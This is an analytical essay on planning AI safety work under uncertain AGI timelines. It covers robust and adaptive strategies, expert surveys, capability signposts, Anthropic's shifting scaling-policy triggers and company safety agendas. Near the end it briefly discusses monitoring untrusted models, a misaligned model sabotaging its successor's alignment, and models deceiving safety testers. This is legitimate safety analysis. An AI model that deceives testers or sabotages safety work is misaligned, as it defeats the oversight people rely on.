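Narayanan and Kapoor's programme is close to a robust agenda. They think nobody can calculate expected values for AI risk, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model. They advise governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

Their preferred policies build resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. They expect these to help whatever AI becomes:

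- protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy
- funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts in government and requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems
- setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about policies that spread control of AI widely, such as releasing open models or having several regulators instead of one. These policies would help if AI is an ordinary technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them for now and prepare to change course.

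They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They grant that it would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if superintelligence were coming, but they think it would do harm if AI proves ordinary. When many applications rely on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as they did with worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. The protection could also collapse as soon as someone leaked a model.

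The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by the same two writers, extends the warning to other drastic measures. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In one of their examples, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Measures that rest on disputed premises can also unite opponents. When California considered an AI safety bill, scholars as well as companies campaigned against it, many because they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

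Resilience is a convincing answer to many kinds of misuse. A terrorist who has help from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can already tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are less hopeful because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a global halt.

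The case that the same work helps in every future is weaker for misaligned takeover. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment and that planners can give speculative risks low priority. The length of takeoff also matters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restricting the best models gives at most a few months before others catch up. Those months hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff, but they could be most of the time available for safety work in a six-month one.

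Resilience also needs more political will than the phrase "no regret" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has so far done little. An executive order that restricts a few companies is much easier to issue.

### What surveys of specialists show

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate technical research areas from a list of 105 by how important each was and how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. Six of the ten areas with the highest combined scores were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with biological weapons. The top area was predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow.

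Eight other areas were important but hard to advance on that budget. All were either security engineering, such as protecting supply chains, or detailed study of how models work internally. Because the question set a two-year limit, this is close to a ranking for short timelines, and the eight areas would probably rise if the question allowed ten years. Only three or four people rated most of the leading areas, so their exact order means little. Evaluation has been popular for some time, though. Interviewees in *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* (2024) were most excited about interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests that need no access to a model's internals) and governance research.

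*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) provides more direct evidence that priorities shift with timelines. It has answers from 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, 43 of whom wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power. Respondents were divided on whether to put more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards fewer.

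The dates may not have caused the difference, since respondents with later dates also tended to think existential risk was lower, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). Critics of the survey said some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so they had to mark one thing down to mark another up. They also noted that the organisers had recommended memos about human power grabs. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

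Only 15% of respondents put technical safety research among the three fields most in need of significantly more resources, which placed it tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and US-China relations were near the top. O'Brien and colleagues asked only about technical work, so their ranking doesn't contradict this one. A better test would ask the same people to rate many specific measures and to say when they expect transformative AI. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* did this with 107 people and 53 possible goals, but it is four years old.

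### Ten kinds of work compared

The table rates ten kinds of work by leverage rather than expected value. Short timelines mean AI research is automated by about 2028, and long ones mean 2035 or later. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one lasts years. Barnett and Scher's halt scenario represents high political will, and their light-touch scenario represents low political will. An asterisk marks a rating inferred from how the work operates. The other ratings are rough grades based on the named source's judgement.

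| Work | Short / long timelines | Fast / slow takeoff | High / low political will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | High / high: O'Brien and colleagues; Sarma and colleagues | Medium* / high* | Medium / medium: Barnett and Scher |
| Security of model weights | Medium / high: O'Brien and colleagues | High* / medium* | High* / medium* |
| Interpretability | Low / high: O'Brien and colleagues | Low* / high* | High* / medium* |
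| Technology for verifying treaties | Low* / high* | Low* / high* | High / low: Barnett and Scher |
| Domestic regulation | Medium* / high: Campos | Low / high: Forethought | High* / low* |
| Training new researchers | Low / high: Forethought | Low* / high* | High* / medium* |
| Safety work in China | Low / high: Forethought | Low* / high* | High* / medium* |
| Automated alignment research | Low / high: Forethought | Low / high: Forethought | Low / medium: Barnett and Scher |
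| Negotiated halt or slowdown | High* / possible harm: Mowshowitz | High* / medium* | High / low: Barnett and Scher |
| Resilience | Medium* / high: Narayanan and Kapoor | Low* / high* | High / medium: Kapoor and Narayanan |

Only evaluation and security rate at least medium in every future. Most of the other work rates higher with long timelines and a slow takeoff, largely because it needs time. An agenda built on evaluation and security loses little if AI comes early and improves quickly, because few other options rate well then. The agenda loses more if AI comes late, because it leaves out interpretability, treaty verification, new researchers and work in China.

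Forethought points out that if each improvement in AI is harder to find, AI research will take longer to automate and the takeoff afterwards will be slower too. Planners therefore need to think hardest about early automation with a fast takeoff and late automation with a slow one.

Some benefits also carry over, mostly from work that assumes AI comes early to futures where it comes late. Researchers who start on urgent problems form a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

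Automated alignment research may have the least time in the futures that need it most. Greenblatt's plans rely on AI systems to take over safety research when there is little political will, but Forethought expects little time to use human-level AI labour if automation comes by the end of 2027. Automating alignment research could also make slow theoretical research more valuable. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, could benefit.

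### Measures that help in one future and harm in another

Publishing AI research could make one future safer and another more dangerous. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, compares ways to share research under an agreement between the US and China. The preferred version makes nearly all algorithms, experiments and training runs public immediately, but keeps the models secure. The project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would then leak to secret projects, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside guarded sites and released censored reports, and 14% if they couldn't leave or send information out.

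Openness would let independent scientists check companies' safety arguments. It would also weaken the incentive to use a dangerous technique, because rivals could copy it at once. A METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence says that evaluators now have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish, which leaves little room to discover problems nobody suspected. The employee acknowledges that full openness would eliminate nearly all the value of companies' trade secrets and erase much of the US lead over China.

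Inspectors could limit what a secret project does with leaked algorithms if an agreement were in force. Without one, publishing algorithmic research would help every competitor, including those that publish nothing, and could not be undone. Even people who want a deal with China disagree about whether to keep algorithms secret. Barnett and Scher rate protecting algorithmic secrets as very helpful for a halt, while *AI 2040* proposes publishing most of them during a slowdown.

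Strong security can also do harm if the US and China keep each other from racing ahead by threatening sabotage. According to Barnett and Scher, security in that case has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see and damage a project. A company that made its data centres impenetrable would weaken that deterrent.

A government can, up to a point, prepare for both a national AI project and an international halt. Barnett and Scher list 18 of their most important research questions and rate 13 as at least moderately helpful for both. Work on stopping the spread of powerful AI, for example, is useful either way. The two plans begin to conflict when a country uses its lead. A national project aims for a decisive advantage over every other country, which gives rivals a reason to race or attack and makes it hard for them to believe an offer of a deal.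 Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for the national project and low for the halt. A supporter of the project might reject those ratings, but would still have to explain why China should trust a country trying to dominate it.

Early warnings can damage credibility. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the scenario's date. By the time of the joint statement in Asterisk seven months later, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Anyone who remembered only the date in the title could reasonably have concluded that the three forecasters had exaggerated. In 2026, new evidence led the group to move its forecasts earlier again, so the early warning may still prove well timed.

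People who warn of a danger using a range of dates lose less credibility if it comes late, but they probably persuade fewer people to act. One respondent in the survey of safety leaders would instead lay the groundwork for a strong response to a serious but survivable AI crisis. Officials could do much of that work without believing in any particular date.

### Valuable everywhere or modest everywhere

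Forecasting what AI models will be able to do is a typical robust project. Barnett and Scher rate it moderately helpful in each of their four scenarios, from a halt to mutual threats of sabotage. They rate six of their 18 questions at least moderately helpful in all four scenarios, but none very helpful in all four.

Other sources show a similar pattern. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* finds that the most cost-effective security work is foundational, such as shared resources and procedures for responding to incidents. It also finds that the most important work tends to need large institutions, governments or deep technical research, and is often among the hardest to do. Many of the research proposals listed in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* matter only in a world that has massively slowed AI down.

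A measure that has to work in every future can't take full advantage of a cooperative government or ten extra years. Information helps little unless someone acts on it. Suppose evaluators detect 60% of dangerous models, and companies or governments act on half of the warnings. The evaluations then stop 30% of the dangerous models. If a regulator with the power to block releases raises the response rate to 90%, the same evaluations stop 54%. Part of the value of work that helps in every future may therefore depend on more specialised work, such as building that regulator.

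Work that is only moderately useful in each scenario can still deserve a large share of the money. Suppose a general project is half as useful as the best specialised project in each of the four scenarios, and each specialised project is useless outside its own. A planner who could fund only one project should choose a specialised one only if its scenario had more than a 50% chance. But if the field had already divided its effort between the four specialised projects in the best way, the next hour would be worth the same on any of them. An hour on the general project would add half that value in each of the four scenarios, so it would be worth twice as much. Real specialised work is rarely so narrow, which reduces this advantage. Of Barnett and Scher's 18 questions, 17 are at least moderately helpful in two or more scenarios.

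Work on two of those questions is very helpful in three scenarios and moderately helpful in the fourth. One is how to protect algorithmic secrets, which *AI 2040* would mostly give up. The other is how companies and governments should respond to an AI emergency. A good emergency plan is useful in many futures partly because it contains separate responses to a stolen model, a rogue AI and a rival's secret project.

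## Whether a plan can change course in time

An emergency plan prepares responses to events that may never happen. An adaptive plan applies the same idea to a whole programme of work, with its signposts and changes of course fixed in advance. It can include work that would be useless in some futures, because that work starts only when the signposts indicate a future where it would be useful.

In the invented example, suppose the planner works on General for the first half of the available time, then sees which future is unfolding and switches to the strategy designed for it. If effects build up evenly over time, this plan scores 5 in the short future, the average of General's 4 and Sprint's 6. In the long future it scores 6, the average of General's 4 and Build's 8. Its largest regret is 2, compared with 3 for the best fixed division of the budget. With a 30% chance of the short future, its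 expected value is 5.7, slightly above the 5.6 from putting everything into Build.

This advantage disappears if Build can't start late. If it needs the whole period, half a period of Build achieves nothing, and switching gains nothing in the long future. The planner does better to stay with General there, and the largest regret returns to 4. One remedy is to start part of Build early. Suppose a quarter of the budget in the first half is enough to make the later work on Build count in full:

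| Plan | Short score | Long score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 75% General and 25% Build throughout | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| General, then switch halfway | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| The same, if Build needs the whole period | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 75% General and 25% Build, then switch halfway | 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The timing of the signal matters too. If the planner can tell the futures apart only after three-quarters of the time has passed, starting with General and then switching has a largest regret of 3, no better than the fixed division. Even to switch halfway through the short future, the planner must recognise after one year that automation is only a year away.

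### Drawing a map of routes

The best-known method for writing such plans is Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed for Dutch water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). They object both to plans for a single most likely future and to fixed robust plans, because either kind is likely to fail if the future differs from those its planners imagined. Planners then have to improvise a change of course.

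Suppose an institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It could apply the method like this:

1. Set an objective precise enough to fail. The institute might aim to find any dangerous ability at least three months before a company releases the model.
2. Work out the conditions under which each present action stops meeting the objective. Haasnoot and colleagues call this an adaptation tipping point. A fixed set of test tasks reaches it when the best models pass nearly all of them.
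3. Estimate when that will happen in each scenario. This is the action's sell-by date, and it only has to be roughly right. The tasks might last one year if progress is fast and four if it is slow.
4. List the actions that could take over, and find their tipping points as well.
5. Draw the possible sequences as a map, much like a metro map. Each line is an action, a terminus marks the point where it stops working, and transfer stations show where planners can change lines. A scorecard next to the map compares the costs and side effects of the routes.
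6. Choose a route, then start its first action and whatever is needed to keep the later ones open.
7. Choose signposts to watch, and for each one set a trigger, the value at which the next action begins.

Part of the institute's plan might look like this:

| Present action | Stops working when | Signpost | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test tasks | The best models pass nearly all of them | Share of tasks passed | Harder tasks, then studies of real research work |
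| Testing released models | Companies keep much stronger models to themselves | Gap between internal and released models | Evaluators working inside companies |
| Access by invitation | A leading company withdraws it | Refusals and redactions | A legal right of access |

The map also shows which routes rule out others. For example, an institute that campaigns against a company in year one may lose the invitation it needs in year two.

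The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next action takes time to prepare. Suppose the best models pass 40% of the tasks today and gain five percentage points a month, and new tasks take six months to write. The institute should start writing when models reach 70%. But faster progress shortens the warning. If models then start gaining ten points a month, they will pass all the old tasks in three months, and the institute will have no usable test for the next three. To be ready at that pace, it would have had to start at 40%.

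Planners don't have to change course at every trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish defensive actions, which protect the existing plan, from corrective ones, which adjust it. Planners can also prepare to use unexpected opportunities, such as a government suddenly wanting to regulate. If the assumptions behind the whole plan have failed, they start again.

Setting a trigger too low causes problems too. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring signposts also requires steady funding and skilled staff, without which it becomes a series of occasional check-ins that give no warning.

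### Forecasts as signposts

The easiest signpost to monitor is a published forecast. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5, according to a chart Ord reproduces in the Forethought essay. The expected date therefore moved about 40 years earlier. Ord also cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI within that time.

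An organisation that planned in 2020 to spend three decades building expertise would have had good reason to change course well before 2025. Such a large shift in forecasts over several years is useful evidence even to someone who distrusts every individual forecast.

Smaller changes in forecasts are much harder to use. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of remote work moved later while Erdil's moved earlier. Kokotajlo's forecasts for other milestones then moved earlier again. A planner could ignore any change that didn't last six months, but waiting to find out would use up six months of the warning.

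AI 2027's dates have been no steadier a guide. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz put progress several months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, since the second is about how much AI speeds up AI research. But someone who used AI 2027 as a timetable would have relaxed after the first and hurried after the second. The scenario's most important date, superintelligence in 2027, is still to come.

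The forecasters closest to the evidence were also surprised when METR found that AI sped up progress by a factor of about two. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### What measurements can show

Measured abilities are more reliable signposts than opinions. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has reached about a working week. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in about seven months and a working year in about twenty. An organisation that planned to change course when AI could complete month-long tasks would have about 13 months' notice of year-long ones, or six or seven months' notice if the doubling time halved.

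The measure has two weaknesses as an alarm. Kinniment and colleagues test public models, but companies use stronger ones internally. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress made a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The data from internal models rule that out. Task lengths also show less about work without checkable answers, where progress is slower.

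Tests also become less informative as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the METR report with these figures, says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have already saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's risk assessment. A saturated test can show that a model is above some level, but not how far above.

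Planners could instead watch the overall pace of progress, but this signal comes late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace at Anthropic. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.) The reasoning goes as follows:

- Capabilities depend on computing power and on software. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
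- Software improvements depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in software, so about four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more work to keep up the pace. This raises the estimate to about ten times.

Cotra stresses that the last figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. In the same simple model, if computing power and software normally contribute equally to progress, researchers who work twice as fast raise the overall pace by only about 20%. Researchers' productivity would therefore give a much earlier signal than overall progress. But it is harder to measure, because the estimates rely heavily on what staff say about their own work.

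Even the company best placed to notice an acceleration in its own development has recognized one only after it happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. A benchmark can reveal faster progress only after someone has done the research and trained the model.

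The past year supports a weaker version of Ord's warning that the uncertainty about timelines won't resolve until events are under way. METR's assessment led many people to change their forecasts by years. But the acceleration it described had already lasted about a year, and careful forecasters still disagreed about 2027. Planners can reasonably hope for months of warning but have little reason to count on years.

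### What can wait

How useful a warning is depends on how long the response takes. Some safety work is quick. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. Ord's example of slow work is the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners.

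The table compares several lead times with the 13 months' notice from the task-length trigger.

| Response | Time from start to effect | Is 13 months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated safeguard testing | Under 8 months | Yes |
| Devices to verify a pause in training | About a year in *AI 2040* | Perhaps, if both governments want it |
| A major law | Just over 3 years for the EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | No |
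| A newly trained researcher | About 4–6 years for a PhD | No |
| A new research field | About 10 years for AI governance | No |

The figure for verification comes from a story in which the US and China have already agreed to cooperate. Nobody has built such a verification system, so the real lead time could be much longer. But governments can act faster than the EU did, especially by executive order or in a crisis.

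Planners can shorten some of these times by doing the slowest parts in advance. Lawyers can draft a bill before any government wants it, and engineers can test verification devices before a treaty exists. These steps cost far less than the full programme, but they still have to begin before the signal. The training of researchers is harder to shorten.

#### Short-timeline work first

These lead times are one argument for focusing on short timelines now, because long-term work can wait until it is clear that AI will come late.Relaxing an urgent plan is also easier than speeding up a patient one.

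The invented example shows how strong this argument can be. If two years pass without automation, the planner knows that the short future hasn't happened, so they could run Sprint for two years and then Build for eight. This plan scores the full 6 in the short future. In the long one it scores 6.6, if each strategy counts in proportion to its time. The largest regret is 1.4, lower than for any plan in the earlier table, and the planner needs no forecast, and no signpost except the date.

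But if Build needs all ten years, the planner who starts with Sprint can only switch to General for the remaining eight. The long score drops to 3.4 and the largest regret rises to 4.6, which is worse than doing General from the start. Ord's examples suggest that much valuable work also needs many years. For instance, governments now want to hire the people who spent the past decade building up AI governance.

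The calendar is also less helpful in reality, because no date rules out the short future for good. A planner who restarted the two-year clock every time a respected forecaster named a date two years away might never begin Build. The planner could prevent this by committing now to start Build on a fixed date, such as January 2029, unless AI research has been automated by then. Another option is to give the slowest work a small budget from the beginning, as in the plan with a regret of 1.5. The argument for doing short-timeline work first is sound when the other work can wait.

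### The triggers in company safety policies

AI companies have written their own adaptive plans, in the form of safety policies with if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Mengesha reports that Anthropic had AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. The policies Mengesha reviewed specify who decides and what evidence they need, and include firm promises to halt or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing.

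Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so outsiders can track what happened to its promises. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place. But Anthropic did turn some future safeguards, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

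Anthropic eased its safety restrictions because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the employee who led the rewrite of the policy, defends the change. It says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals made no similar ones, but was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

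The current policy still has triggers for delay, but they depend on competitors as well as on Anthropic's models:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that passes its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it has done so.
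- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

This list leaves out a close race against careless rivals, although a promise to stop would be hardest to keep in that future and might matter most there. For other cases, Anthropic says in the policy only that it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

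#### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and revised it again in April and July 2026. A model now meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The July revision excluded cases in which AI only keeps overall progress from slowing. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

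That revision took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the required two. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, lean towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

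On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold as a company, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible. A trigger based on expectations can take effect before the damage is done, but outsiders can't check the expectations behind this one. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR had to leave the company's forecasts out of its public report.

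Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy instead lists work the company plans to do, such as ambitious security research, logging and checking all critical AI development, and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

#### Which commitments survived

| Commitment or threshold | Record up to December 2026 |
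|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards for the next level aren't ready | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Define tests for each safety level before reaching it | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Stronger safeguards if a model can copy itself and survive on its own | Replaced in October 2024 by a checkpoint that prompts more testing |
| Safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | Still in force, but one had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months |
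| Threshold for automating AI research | Revised several times, then declared met in November 2026 |
| Regular risk reports | Published in February and August 2026 |
| Automated safeguard testing by January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 |

The entry on weapons safeguards shows that a trigger can work and the response still fail. Anthropic had its safeguards in place, but according to the blog review of its August report, it took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Publishing risk reports on time doesn't guarantee their quality either. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

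An adaptive plan should change when its assumptions prove wrong, so revising a trigger isn't necessarily a failure. Anthropic seems to have learned something when it downgraded the threshold for self-copying, since it had concluded that the abilities it first described didn't require stronger safeguards. Dropping the promise to pause is harder to describe as learning, because competition was already expected in 2023. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats that change as abandoning a commitment. Anthropic may still be right that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe, but in that case the original promise was a poor plan.

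On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Its chief executive announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for AI legislation. A pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models internally, where AI speeds up AI research, but it is still a costly precaution.

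This fits Mowshowitz's prediction in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies will change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. Such judgement may sometimes produce better decisions than a fixed rule. But governments and rival companies can't plan around a pause they can't predict from the policy.

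Mengesha explains that companies resist stricter triggers because these expose trade-offs and reduce managers' freedom to respond to competitors. The proposed remedy is a financial penalty, such as a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger went off. For this to work, someone outside the company would have to be able to tell that the trigger had gone off.

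## What the safety agendas of AI companies do

A company's safety policy sets out when it should add safeguards or stop, while its research agenda shows which futures its staff prepare for in the meantime. The agendas published by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI started from different designs. Google DeepMind wants safeguards that work whenever AGI comes, Anthropic described a portfolio of research, and OpenAI set a deadline.

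### Safeguards for any date

Google DeepMind comes closest to a robust agenda. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper describes the arrival date of such AI as very uncertain but 2030 as plausible, and therefore calls for "anytime" safeguards, which a company could quickly add to the way it already trains and runs its models.

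With most technologies, developers can release a product in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. That doesn't work if one failure could do serious harm to humanity, so developers have to prepare before the evidence is clear and may prepare for the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues compromise by working now on risks that could follow from foreseeable abilities and deferring the rest. Their approach rests on five assumptions:

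| Assumption | What it means for the work |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's basic methods | Safeguards can build on current training |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | People will need AI's help to supervise AI |
| The date is uncertain and could be soon | Safeguards must be ready at short notice |
| AI may speed up AI research | AI may have to do more of the safety research |
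| Abilities will not leap ahead of computing power and research effort | Researchers can test safeguards on each new generation of models and plan only a few steps ahead |

The last assumption allows for very fast progress in calendar time, but it rules out a single jump from chatbots to a system that could do all human work.

The agenda has two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to train the model to pursue the intended goals. People may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are, so a second copy of the model can point out flaws to a human judge. Researchers also look for situations in which the model still behaves badly and train it on those situations.

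As a second line of defense, the company assumes that the training has failed and treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and logging its actions. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor.

These defences are less interchangeable in a fast takeoff, when AI would have to do most of the safety research. Shah and colleagues point out that only the first line of defence allows one generation of AI to align the next. Good security might prevent a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but the model would have no reason to do its best work on its successor, and people would struggle to detect sabotage. In a slow takeoff, human researchers could do more of the work. The agenda is therefore more robust to changes in when AGI arrives than to changes in how fast AI improves afterwards.

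Shah and colleagues also consider how their first assumption could fail. If today's methods stop producing progress, much of their research will become irrelevant, but so will much of the danger. If a different method replaces them, many of the plans will no longer fit and the company will have to rethink its approach. Blocking access to a dangerous model prevents misuse only under two further conditions, that criminals can't build an equivalent system from easily copied parts and that they can't switch to a less careful company's model. Critics reasonably count at least eight conditions in the plan, although some failures would matter much more than others.

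The paper leaves out several large topics:

- governance, which Shah and colleagues call "equally if not more important"
- harms that arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact
- new dangers from superintelligence
- goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns during use

For goal drift, they recommend watching how well models learn new things during use as a signpost, but they don't specify a trigger (the level at which work on the problem should begin).

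They also leave out slow research such as agent foundations and formal methods (using mathematical proof to check how a system behaves), though they accept that it could provide more safety if there is time for it. Like General in the invented example, they give up some of what a long timeline would allow in order to have something ready if the timeline is short.

### A portfolio sorted by difficulty

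Anthropic sorted futures by how hard alignment would be, and gave much less attention to dates. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three cases:

| Case | What is true | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce everyday harms and perhaps help governments with job losses and shifts in power |
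| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm so that governments and others prevent its development |

In a slightly less pessimistic case, the world might halt AI progress while safety research continued.

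Anthropic called this a portfolio but didn't plan a separate programme for each case. It worked on better safety techniques and better ways to test them, and expected both to help in all three cases. The tests would show that a model was safe if the techniques worked, and would provide evidence for stopping if they kept failing. The harder alignment proved to be, the more the balance would shift towards tests that expose flaws.

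Anthropic aimed its programme mainly at the intermediate case, where it thought research would make the most difference. This is the leverage argument described earlier, although Anthropic did not say how likely each case was or what share of the budget each received.

The hardest part of this plan is finding out which case is true. A model that passes every test may be aligned or may be deceiving the testers, so the most pessimistic futures could look like optimistic ones until AI is very powerful. Anthropic made a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, because it thought other methods had almost no chance of telling these futures apart. It promised that, until it had enough evidence, it would act as though the pessimistic case might be true.

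But Anthropic also built leading models because it believed serious safety research needed them. It made the same choice in all three cases, though in the pessimistic one this could do harm by making dangerous AI arrive sooner. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict and said it had held back the first version of Claude from public release in 2022. It still concluded that staying far behind the leading companies would slow vital research too much.

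#### What changed by 2026

Anthropic now organises its aims by outcome. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five "pillars", beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. Its safety roadmap adds dated goals and the company's confidence in meeting them. For instance, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would meet its goal for automated safeguard testing, which it finished early.

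Anthropic's research has changed less than its framework. According to the company's *Alignment* page, the team works on training methods and on evaluation and oversight, much the same division as in 2023. Outsiders can check goals with deadlines more easily than the old promise to adjust quickly to new evidence. But a goal for next January doesn't show what the company would do if alignment turned out to be nearly impossible.

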